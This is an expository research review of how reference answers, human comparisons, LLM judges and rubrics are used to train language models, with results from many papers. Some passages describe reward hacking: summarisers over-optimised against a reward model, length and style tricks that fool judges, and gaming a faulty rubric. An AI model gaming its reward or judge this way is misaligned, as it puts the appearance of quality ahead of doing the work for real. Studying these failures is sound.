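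Long references also hide the effect of the reasoning. The model predicts each word with all the reference's earlier words in view, so after "Ice floats because it is less dense than", it gives "water" a high probability whatever its reasoning was. Many words in a long answer are like this, so an average over all of them changes little when the reasoning improves. A product of the probabilities becomes vanishingly small. If the model gives each token of a 300-token reference a probability of 0.5, the product is about $5 \times 10^{-91}$. Reasoning that raises every probability to 0.55 makes the product about 2.6 trillion times as large, but it is still practically zero.

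Taking the logarithm turns these numbers into −208 and −179, which are usable. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several versions of the reward and found that only those based on log-probability worked on both short, checkable answers and long ones. This conflicts with Zhou and colleagues, who point out that earlier log-probability methods did worse than training with a checker. They suggest one reason may be that those methods trained the model to write the reference even after bad reasoning, in which case the logarithm was not the cause.

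*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) addresses the wording problem more directly. The model writes its own answer, and the reward is based on how probable the reference is given that answer. After writing "1.6", the model should assign a high probability to "8/5" as an answer to the same question, so an equivalent answer can earn a high reward without matching the reference's form. For an open question, the reward still depends on how well the answer predicts one person's text, and a better answer may not predict that text any better.

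## The view that human comparisons should replace the reference

A similarity reward can't credit an improvement that the reference's writer didn't think of, but a person comparing two answers can. The person who wrote "Ice floats because it is less dense than water" would probably prefer candidate A after reading it, since the point about expansion is easy to appreciate once someone else has made it. The label "A is better than the reference" would then contain information that wasn't in the reference.

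*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, makes this argument from experience. Many of the team initially preferred supervised fine-tuning, because a written answer gives the model more to learn from than a single choice does, but reinforcement learning on comparisons proved highly effective. Annotators vary widely in writing skill, and a model trained on their answers learns the bad ones as well as the good. Its performance is also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". Annotators are arguably more consistent when they compare answers, and they can give useful feedback on answers that none of them would have written. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the argument and adds that choosing is much easier than writing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives a related reason, that people can often express an intuition by choosing even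 when nobody can turn it into a rule.

The evidence in *Llama 2* itself is indirect. The worst answers became rarer over successive rounds of training, but the paper cites other studies for the claim that language models write better than annotators on some tasks.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Three years earlier, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, using as references the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that people had added to their own posts. The team kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships.

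They first trained models on these references with SFT. Paid labelers then compared pairs of summaries written by various models and by the posters. Before seeing the post, the labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities. They then recorded their preference on a nine-point scale. A reward model learned from about 65,000 of these comparisons, and PPO trained the summariser to raise the reward model's score, with the usual KL penalty. This stage needs posts but no references, so it could also use posts whose summaries had failed the filter.

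Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. They preferred the summaries of a 6.7B model trained on comparisons about 70% of the time. They gave 45% of that model's summaries the top mark for overall quality, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from an SFT model of the same size.

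In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. His own summary describes him as terrified and leaves out the cycling. The 6.7B model's summary includes the cycling and his question about what to do and bring. It also describes him as a bit nervous and excited, which is closer to the post.

This is strong evidence that comparisons can take a model past these particular references. It is weaker evidence that comparing is better than writing, because the posters were writing for other Reddit users, while the labelers had instructions, training and feedback from the researchers. For a fair test, the researchers would have had to pay the same labelers to spend the same number of hours writing summaries, and then train a model on those. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* acknowledges this in its appendices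 and says that such a baseline was too expensive.

The labelers also preferred the first three sentences of CNN/DailyMail articles to the reference summaries, rating them 6.23 on average against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The three sentences were about 50% longer, but Stiennon and colleagues estimate that they would still have scored slightly higher at equal length. In 20 of 143 cases the labelers rated the article's opening at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The 6.7B model trained on Reddit comparisons scored 5.25 on these articles without any training on news, close to the 5.40 of a model fine-tuned on the news references.

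Researchers still use the Reddit data. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses the full release, which contains about 177,000 usable comparisons between summaries from 81 sources.

#### Optimising ROUGE instead

Stiennon and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model with ROUGE, which measures closeness to the reference. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3B SFT model and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model. Labelers then compared the chosen summaries with the references. With ROUGE, quality stopped improving sooner and peaked at a much lower win rate than with any of the reward models.

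This result comes from selecting among finished outputs, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning on ROUGE would have done. But a low peak is expected, because a perfect search by ROUGE would return a copy of the reference, which would win half of the comparisons.

ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. When labelers compared two summaries by the same SFT model, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time. For two summaries by a model trained on comparisons, ROUGE matched only about 50% of their choices, which is chance level, while the reward model still matched 62%. If the same holds for other tasks, ranking by closeness to the reference should help weak models most.

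### SLiC with human preferences

SLiC's rank loss requires only a ranking of two outputs, so human comparisons can replace the similarity measure that ranks them. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) made this change in *SLiC-HF*. They kept SLiC's SFT regulariser but tried two target texts for it, the human reference and the best-ranked of the model's own outputs.

The experiments used Reddit posts and human comparisons of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset, with a 770-million-parameter model that had gone through SFT on the posters' own summaries. The direct variant of the method trains on the labelled pairs as they are. It is almost as simple as SFT, but other models wrote most of the summaries in those pairs, and the model being trained might rarely write anything like them.

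In the other variant, sample-and-rank, the model writes eight summaries of each post. An 11B ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, then compares them in a knockout tournament, and each of the seven matches gives one training pair. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues also tried a reward model of the same size, which scores one summary at a time. On held-out comparisons, the ranking model matched the human choice 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%.

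The win rates in the table are against the posters' summaries, with the ranking model as the judge:

| Training | Target text | Words | ROUGE-L | Win rate (ranking model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | reference | 23.6 | 26.81 | 44.96% |
| More SFT on the summaries people preferred | – | 31.2 | 24.57 | 51.65% |
| More SFT on the best of eight outputs | – | 28.3 | 26.56 | 65.43% |
| Direct | reference | 41.0 | 24.72 | 82.92% |
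| Sample-and-rank, reward model | reference | 38.4 | 24.81 | 82.42% |
| Sample-and-rank, reward model | best output | 38.6 | 24.92 | 83.52% |
| Sample-and-rank, ranking model | reference | 38.0 | 25.35 | 86.21% |
| Sample-and-rank, ranking model | best output | 37.5 | 25.54 | 85.51% |

In the last four rows, replacing the human reference with the model's own best-ranked output as the target lowered the win rate by 0.7 points with the ranking model and raised it by 1.1 with the reward model. So human references made almost no difference after SFT. But the SFT stage that produced the starting model also used human references, and the experiment doesn't show whether that stage could do without them.

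The losing outputs seem to matter more. Further SFT on the best of eight outputs reached 65.43%, while training on the difference between better and worse outputs reached about 86%. Some of this gap may come from length, because the second method's summaries were about a third longer.

The direct variant's 82.92% win rate needs particular caution. Its summaries kept getting longer during training, so Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used the ranking model to decide which version to keep, then used the same model to measure the win rate. No human evaluation of this variant supports the figure.

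SLiC-HF reports a human comparison for its sample-and-rank variant, using the ranking model and the best outputs as targets. Crowd workers saw four summaries of each of 100 posts, with three workers per post. They chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best for 73% of the posts, the reference for 13%, and the two SFT models' summaries for 5% each. On a five-point scale, SLiC-HF averaged 3.82 and the reference 3.17. The workers also judged 97% of the SLiC-HF summaries to be factual, compared with 94% of the references. On this evidence, the ranking model's rating of this variant was about right.

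In a separate comparison, people preferred this model's summaries 66% of the time over those from Stiennon and colleagues' much larger PPO model. But the two models were about even when their summaries were similar in length.

The ranking model also rated an 11B model's summaries above the references on 62.34% of posts after SFT alone. If those ratings are right, a large enough model can beat these references without training on human comparisons. SLiC-HF raised the 11B model's win rate to 96.10%.

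### Putting the reference in a ranked list

Replacing the reference doesn't have to mean throwing it away. It can compete with the model's outputs and take whatever place it earns.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, rank answers from any source, including the model in training, stronger models and human experts. A reward model or a person gives each answer a score $r_i$, and the language model gives it an average log-probability per token, $p_i$. The loss is

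$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}}(\theta) = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) - \log P_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)$$

The first term of RRHF's loss is BRIO's ranking loss without the margins, so a pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer is more probable per token. The second is an SFT loss on the highest-scoring answer, where BRIO always uses the reference. If candidate A scores higher than the reference about ice, RRHF applies the SFT loss to A.

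Yuan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt. They added four outputs from Alpaca-7B and scored all six with a reward model. Alpaca averaged −1.18 before any further training, slightly above the dataset's preferred answers at −1.24. SFT on the preferred answers lowered Alpaca's average to −1.46, while RRHF raised it to −1.03, the same as PPO. The drop after SFT is what the argument against matching predicts for a model that is already better than its targets.

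Human raters also favored the RRHF model's answers over the dataset's preferred ones, with 59% wins, 30% ties and 11% losses. This doesn't show that the model beat human writing, because the dataset's answers appear to be an AI assistant's replies that people chose between, although one of the paper's captions calls them human-written.

Preference ranking optimization (PRO), which Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, uses the whole order at once. For $n$ answers from best ($y^1$) to worst ($y^n$), with $p_k$ again for the average log-probability per token, the ranking loss is

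$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{p_i}}$$

The best answer first competes with all the others, then drops out, and the second best competes with those that remain. The term $e^{p_k}$ is the typical probability of a token in the answer (the geometric mean). Take the physics teacher's order for the answers about ice, which was A, the reference, B, C, and suppose that the typical token probabilities are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The three fractions are then

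$$\frac{0.4}{1.7} \approx 0.24, \qquad \frac{0.5}{1.3} \approx 0.38, \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.38$$

and the loss is about 3.4. The reference appears in the first fraction as an answer to beat, and in the second as the answer that should beat B and C. In SPIN, by contrast, it always wins. PRO adds an SFT loss on the top answer, as RRHF does.

On the Anthropic pairs, PRO's 7B model scored 55.4 out of 100 on a separate reward model, compared with 52.8 for DPO and 48.8 for SFT. Adding one ChatGPT answer to each pair raised PRO's score to 68.0, close to ChatGPT's own 68.5. But SFT on the highest-scoring of the three answers reached 63.8, so most of the improvement probably came from training on ChatGPT's text.

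Three annotators compared the PRO model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones, and PRO won 22.5% of the comparisons, tied 56.25% and lost 21.25%. With GPT-4 as the judge, PRO won 55% and lost 41%. Song and colleagues say both evaluations favour PRO, but its wins and losses were nearly equal in the human one.

#### Edited answers

A model trained on ranked answers can learn only as much as the best answer allows. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2, both answers were unsafe, so the annotator could only pick the less bad one. A person who can see what is wrong with an answer can often fix it, even if they couldn't have written all of it themselves.

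*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which annotators chose the better of two answers and could then improve it, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback to revise it. Some prompts therefore have three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The team trained only on pairs where the annotator had called the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better", and discarded those whose answers were too similar in quality.

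Ranking the edited answer first assumes that editing improves it. Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked labelers to improve existing summaries. Other labelers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the edited one about 85% of the time. An edited answer is in effect a new reference, but the person writes it by revising the model's best attempt instead of starting from scratch.

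### Length, style and other ways to mislead a judge

The main objection to comparisons is that people may reward the wrong things, and a reward model may then exaggerate their mistakes. Matching a reference leaves less room for this. Stiennon and colleagues report the problem in an earlier OpenAI project, where labelers liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor.

Length is the best-documented bias. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other labelers preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, labelers preferred it 88.6% of the time and the model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. Style can also mislead a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is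 asking for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, and the 6.7B model did so 25% of the time.

Small errors like these can grow once a model trains on the score. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labelers liked the lightly trained ones. With further training, the reward model's scores kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The most heavily trained model wrote long, strange summaries that still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. Selecting summaries by ROUGE also failed when pushed too far, and sooner, so switching back to ROUGE wouldn't solve the problem.

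One reply is to measure the effect of length and subtract it. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression to the labelers' choices, in which each model $m$ has a quality $q_m$ and $\ell_m$ is the length of its summary:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = q_A - q_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

Setting the last term to zero estimates what labelers would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. The 6.7B model's win rate against the references then falls from about 70% to about 65%. Length also accounts for about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size. The correction may be too large, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and labelers saw the largest improvement in coverage.

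Another reply is to forbid long answers. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) requires models to summarise a post in fewer than 48 words and counts any summary over 48 words as a loss, regardless of how GPT-4o, the judge, would have rated it. This removes the reward for going over the limit, but a model can still gain by writing right up to it. Stiennon and colleagues' models also had a length limit, and their summaries tended to come close to it.

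A third is to collect better comparisons and keep collecting them. The Llama 2 team gathered new comparisons of its latest models' answers every week to keep the reward model accurate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons between answers from 17 models, had three to five annotators judge each pair. It keeps the three judgments that agree most and drops the pair if even those differ widely. This should reduce random errors. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But using several annotators can't remove a bias they share. If all of them are impressed by long answers, they will agree, and the pair will stay in the dataset.

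None of these replies helps when the judge can't tell which answer is better, as with the pharmacist's warning about kidney function. Stiennon and colleagues list as an open problem tasks that people can't easily evaluate, and suggest training other models to help the judges.

The case for comparisons also depends on who would otherwise write the references. Language models easily outperform Reddit posters, but they may not outperform professional authors. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained a reward model for writing quality, mainly on edits that creative-writing graduate students had made to AI-generated paragraphs. This reward model scored 50 texts by award-winning authors above those of every language model tested, including GPT-4.5. When the students and the language models wrote paragraphs from the same detailed outline, the students scored significantly higher, with a median of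 8.6. The reward model had learned from similar writers, so it may favour their style, and newer language models may do better. But if its scores are right, the human text should usually be at the top of a ranked list for this kind of writing.

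## The view that a reference should inform a judge

The argument for keeping the reference and showing it to a judge is that the judge can use it to check facts and spot omissions, but can still prefer an output that differs from it. A rater without medical training can compare two candidates with the pharmacist's answer and see that one omits its warning about kidney function. Similarly, a judge that knows no physics can see that candidate C contradicts the reference about ice and that candidate A agrees with it about density. The judge may also give A credit for its extra explanation.

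In the work below, the judge is a language model, and its instructions or training determine how far it can depart from the reference.

### Two prompts for a judge

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, wrote two prompts that each show the judge an instruction, a reference and two outputs.

In RefEval, the judge decides which output follows the instruction better. RefEval describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and the judge should check the outputs' facts against it and consider how closely each output matches it. The judge should also expect outputs to be brief unless the instruction asks for an explanation, and discourage extraneous content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output".

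With RefMatch, the judge chooses the output that is more similar to the reference, where similarity isn't meant to be word overlap. The judge first identifies which parts of the reference matter for the instruction, and shared words don't count if the output fails to follow the instruction.

Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The test used 1,385 pairs of outputs from five datasets, in which people had already chosen the better output. GPT-4o, which Shi and colleagues consider more capable than any of the 11 judges, wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the share of verdicts that matched the human choice:

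| Prompt | Without a reference | With a reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LLMBar, an earlier test of judges | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| From HREF, another earlier test | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| By Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | RefMatch 77.7%, RefEval 79.1% |

Adding a reference to the earlier prompts raised accuracy by about 2 points. The gain with RefEval was 5.4 points, so explaining in the prompt what to do with the reference seems to matter a lot.

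Weak judges generally gained the most. RefEval raised the score of Mistral-Nemo, a 12B model, from 63.7% to 73.2%, but that of Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse with a reference than without. The gain also depended on which model wrote the reference. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from the much weaker Tulu-2-7B, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. A 7B judge gained about 2 points even from Tulu's references.

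#### References edited by a person

A judge as strong as GPT-4o gains little from references it wrote itself. Its accuracy was 86.8% without them and 87.6% with RefEval. To test whether better references would help, Shi and colleagues used what their abstract calls human-written references. These were GPT-4o's own drafts, which a co-author had edited for 23 of the 319 comparisons in LLMBar-Adversarial, a dataset in which the worse outputs are designed to look appealing. The editor saw the instruction and the draft, but not the outputs or the human verdict.

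With the edited references, GPT-4o's accuracy on this dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 86.7% to 88.6%. Without any reference, both had scored about 85%. GPT-4o had judged all 23 comparisons wrongly with its own references, so new references could hardly have lowered its score. GPT-4.1's gain is better evidence, although the two models probably make some of the same mistakes. The experiment shows that correcting faulty references helps strong judges, but it doesn't test references that people wrote from scratch.

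### Training a model with itself as the judge

Shi and colleagues then used RefEval to train two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with SFT on Tulu 3's data. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote a reference for each of about 60,000 instructions.

The first stage is SFT on these references. In the second stage, the model writes five answers to each instruction and judges all ten possible pairs, using DeepSeek's answer as a reference. The answer with the best average result becomes the preferred response, the one with the worst becomes the rejected response, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO. Both answers in a pair come from the model, whereas SPIN always uses the reference as the preferred response.

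For comparison, other models went through the same two stages but chose their pairs differently: by ROUGE or BERTScore against the reference, by the model's own judgment without a reference, or by ArmoRM, an 8B reward model. (BLEU, which BLEUBERI uses, wasn't among the measures.) Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, has a GPT-4-class model compare a model's answers with GPT-4's. The AlpacaEval scores are the length-controlled ones:

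| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with itself as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
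| SFT, then DPO with itself as judge, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| SFT, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

RefEval scored higher than SFT alone on both tests, by 19.2 and 16.5 points for Llama and by 21.2 and 17.6 for Qwen. The paper's introduction gives Llama's gains as the maximum, but Qwen's are larger. Judging without the reference produced 70% to 87% of these gains. Showing the judge the reference added 5.6 and 4.9 points for Llama, and 4.9 and 2.3 for Qwen. The 2.3-point gain may be noise, since the Arena-Hard scores are uncertain by 2 to 3 points either way.

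The comparison with ROUGE and BERTScore is clearer evidence for using a judge. All three methods had the same references, and RefEval beat BERTScore by about 14 points on AlpacaEval with both models. It also roughly matched ArmoRM without the preference data that ArmoRM needed. The improvement over judging without a reference was especially large for coding and mathematics, which fits the argument that references help judges check facts.

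In the fixed-judge experiment by Bou and colleagues, the judge was also given a real abstract, but the model still learned to exploit the judge. The risk is smaller here because the judging happens once, before DPO begins, so the model can't keep adjusting its outputs to fool the judge.

#### Did the students pass their teacher?

DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, well above both trained models. The gap doesn't show that the method has a ceiling, because the trained models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and may be too small to match DeepSeek-V3 under any training.

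A weaker teacher would better test whether Llama can overtake its teacher. Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, and RefEval scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 42.6 and 41.7 when the judge didn't see the reference. The Arena-Hard score is almost the same as with DeepSeek's references, while the AlpacaEval score is almost 29 points lower. But they don't report GPT-4o-mini's own scores, so we can't tell whether Llama overtook it.

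### Does the prompt bring a ceiling back?

RefEval's rule against content beyond the reference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the judge may prefer an answer better than the reference. Suppose a model samples an exact copy of the reference about ice and a candidate A that adds an explanation. If the judge applies the rule literally, it chooses the copy. The judge could instead accept A's explanation as relevant, because a question beginning with "why" calls for one. But the prompt doesn't specify when extra content is an improvement.

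The rule should do less harm when the outputs are clearly worse than the reference. Between A and C, the judge should still choose A, because C contradicts the reference. Any ceiling would matter mainly when at least one output is about as good as the reference. Small models probably write few answers as good as DeepSeek-V3's, so Shi and colleagues' training results provide little evidence for or against a ceiling.

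RefMatch, which is based only on similarity to the reference, helped the 11 weaker judges. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 86.8% to 84.6% when GPT-4o judged with its own references. So similarity to the reference seems to be a good guide for a judge that knows less than the reference's writer, but not for one that knows as much.

Shi and colleagues also tried a variant of RefEval that forbids content beyond what the instruction calls for, instead of content beyond the reference. The weaker judges' accuracy fell from 79.1% to 75.2%, while GPT-4o's only fell from 87.6% to 87.1%. They also changed other parts of the prompt, so the effect of this rule alone is unclear. Still, a strong judge apparently loses little accuracy with a looser prompt, which a model would need once its answers were about as good as the references.

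### Reward models that take a reference

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught a reward model to use the reference through training rather than through an explanation in a prompt. Their model, POLAR, takes a prompt, a reference and a candidate, and outputs a single score.

POLAR first learns from text without human labels. One language model continues a piece of text twice, giving $a$ and $a'$, and a different model continues it once, giving $b$. With $r(x, y^*, y)$ for the score of a candidate $y$ given a reference $y^*$, the loss is

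$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POLAR}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a, a') - r(x, a, b)\big)$$

POLAR first learns to score a pair of texts higher when the same model wrote both than when different models did. The texts came from 184 models and training checkpoints. POLAR then learns from about 150,000 examples in which people ranked three outputs. The best output serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst.

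Dou and colleagues then used POLAR as the reward in PPO. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references for this stage, without any human annotators. The scores are averages over 20 benchmarks:

| Model in training | Before | SFT on the references | Best other reward model | POLAR-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | – | 49.6 | 56.3 |
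| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 54.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

SFT on the references hardly helped the two smaller models it was tried on, while POLAR, with the same references, raised their averages by about 6 points. The comparison with other reward models is less even, because they scored outputs without a reference. Dou and colleagues also tried giving them one, but training results got worse.

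The reference accounts for about 1 point of POLAR's lead, and the first stage of training for a further 2.4. Dou and colleagues skipped that stage and trained two 7B reward models on the human rankings alone, one with a reference and one without, then used each to train InternLM3-8B. InternLM3-8B scored 59.7 with the reward model that had no reference, 60.8 with the one that had a reference, and 63.2 with the full POLAR.

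POLAR's scores also strongly favor the reference itself. In an example from Dou and colleagues, the task is to count the r's in "strawberry", and the reference states only that there are three. An exact copy scores 0.69 and a slight rewording scores −1.34. A candidate that spells out the word, counts the r's and gives the right answer scores −6.48, not very far above the plain wrong answer "2" at −9.52.

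The second example asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A copy of the reference scores 0.47, and a different summary that Dou and colleagues consider witty and concise scores −6.92. A version of the reference that replaces the novel's spice and sandworms with magic and dark wizards scores −7.71. POLAR ranks the answers correctly in both examples, though some readers might prefer the worked answer about "strawberry" to the bare one. But a good answer in different words scores far closer to a false one than to the copy. Training on these scores therefore rewards approaching the reference much more than finding an equally good alternative. Two examples can't show how common this is, but it is expected from POLAR's objective, since the score is meant to measure how similar the candidate's author is to the reference's.

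### Rubrics derived from references

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. If a language model writes the rubric after reading the reference, the judge doesn't have to compare outputs with the reference directly, and the rubric can include criteria that the reference doesn't meet.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had o3-mini and GPT-4o write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The prompt asks for 7 to 20 criteria per question and calls the reference ideal "but not necessarily exhaustive". Each criterion is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge, GPT-4o mini, decides whether the output meets each one. With $c_j = 1$ if the output $y$ meets criterion $j$, $c_j = 0$ if it doesn't, and $w_j$ for the criterion's weight, the reward is

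$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In one of their examples, the question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The whole reference is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." The table scores a copy of this reference and an invented, fuller answer on the rubric that o3-mini wrote:

| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight | Copy of the reference | Fuller answer |
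| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says that ethanol dissolves more | Essential | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Contrasts polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | Essential | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Discusses solubility constants | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Explains how "immulcifiers" change solubility | Important | 0.7 | no | no |
| Analyses the properties of the acid and solvents | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
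| Doesn't apply constants for ionic compounds to boric acid | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Adds further examples or detail | Optional | 0.3 | no | no |
| **Reward** | | | 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36 | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 |

The reference earns only 0.36, so it is not a ceiling for this reward. The criteria it fails came from the question and o3-mini, though, not from the reference's writer. Not all of them are sensible. The question contains "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and o3-mini copied it into the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as overfitting to brittle rubrics, and here a model could gain reward by inventing a sentence about immulcifiers.

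When the reference does state a fact, a rubric can require answers to match it. In another example, the question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. The reference recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric makes this dose an essential criterion. If the reference were wrong, an answer with the correct dose would fail one of the most heavily weighted criteria.

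#### Results with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues found that having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating worked slightly better than adding up scores for each criterion. In their main experiments, the overall rating beat a judge with neither rubric nor reference by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its advantage over a judge that rated outputs against the reference was small.

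A second experiment compared the options on HealthBench more directly. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. Gunjal and colleagues describe the dataset's reference answers as expert-written, with clinicians having vetted most of them:

| Training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on the expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge with neither reference nor rubric | 23.9% |
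| Judge with the reference | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Judge with a rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

This is some of the best evidence for the view, because people had at least vetted most of the references. Showing the reference to the judge added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. SFT on the same kind of answers did worst. But HealthBench scores answers with physicians' rubrics, which probably favours models trained on rubrics. Small differences are also unreliable here, since a rubric written from the reference scored 37.2% in another test with apparently similar settings. The lead over the physicians' rubrics may therefore be chance.

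The reference may also matter less when a stronger model writes the rubric. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%, only 1.7 points below the score from rubrics that o3-mini wrote with references.

#### Later rubric methods

Several later methods derive the criteria from something other than a human reference. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) has the model synthesise a substitute reference and derives yes-or-no criteria from it. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an agent gather evidence and derives the criteria from that evidence. This could help when a single reference is incomplete or wrong.

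*ARES* (2026) generates questions and rubrics from raw documents. In one of its comparisons, training with a general rubric averaged 51.8 over seven scores, compared with 46.3 for training with a reference answer. About nine-tenths of that gap comes from one score, which was 45.7 with the general rubric and 10.5 with the reference answer. The other six average 52.8 and 52.2, respectively. On this evidence, rewarding agreement with a reference usually works about as well as using a general rubric, but can fail badly on some kinds of task.

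A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the model improves. Once all the sampled answers to the question about boric acid name ethanol, the first criterion adds the same amount to every reward and cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric during training for this reason. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric's writer alongside the model, partly because a rubric from a fixed teacher model is limited by that teacher's capability. A model that has surpassed its references could therefore still be limited by whatever wrote its rubrics.

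## Whether the training objectives stop at the reference

A model trained on references could stop at their level for two reasons. The loss may be lowest when the model writes just like the references, in which case better answers would raise it. Alternatively, better answers may lower the loss, but training ends before the model learns to write them. More data and better optimisation might remove the second limit but not the first. If a perfect fit would copy all the references' mistakes, an imperfect fit may even help by leaving some out.

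### What each objective aims at

For SFT, imagine averaging the loss over all the answers that people might write to a prompt. The average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y^* \sim P_{\text{data}}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big] = H(P_{\text{data}}) + \text{KL}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the writers' answers, a measure of how varied they are, and training can't change it. The KL divergence is zero only when the model's distribution equals the writers'. A perfect SFT model therefore writes each answer as often as the writers would. SPIN converges to the same distribution. Suppose answers are rated for quality from 0 to 10, and three out of ten writers would write an answer rated 4, six would write one rated 6, and one would write one rated 9. The perfect SFT model writes these answers in the same proportions, so their average quality is 5.7.

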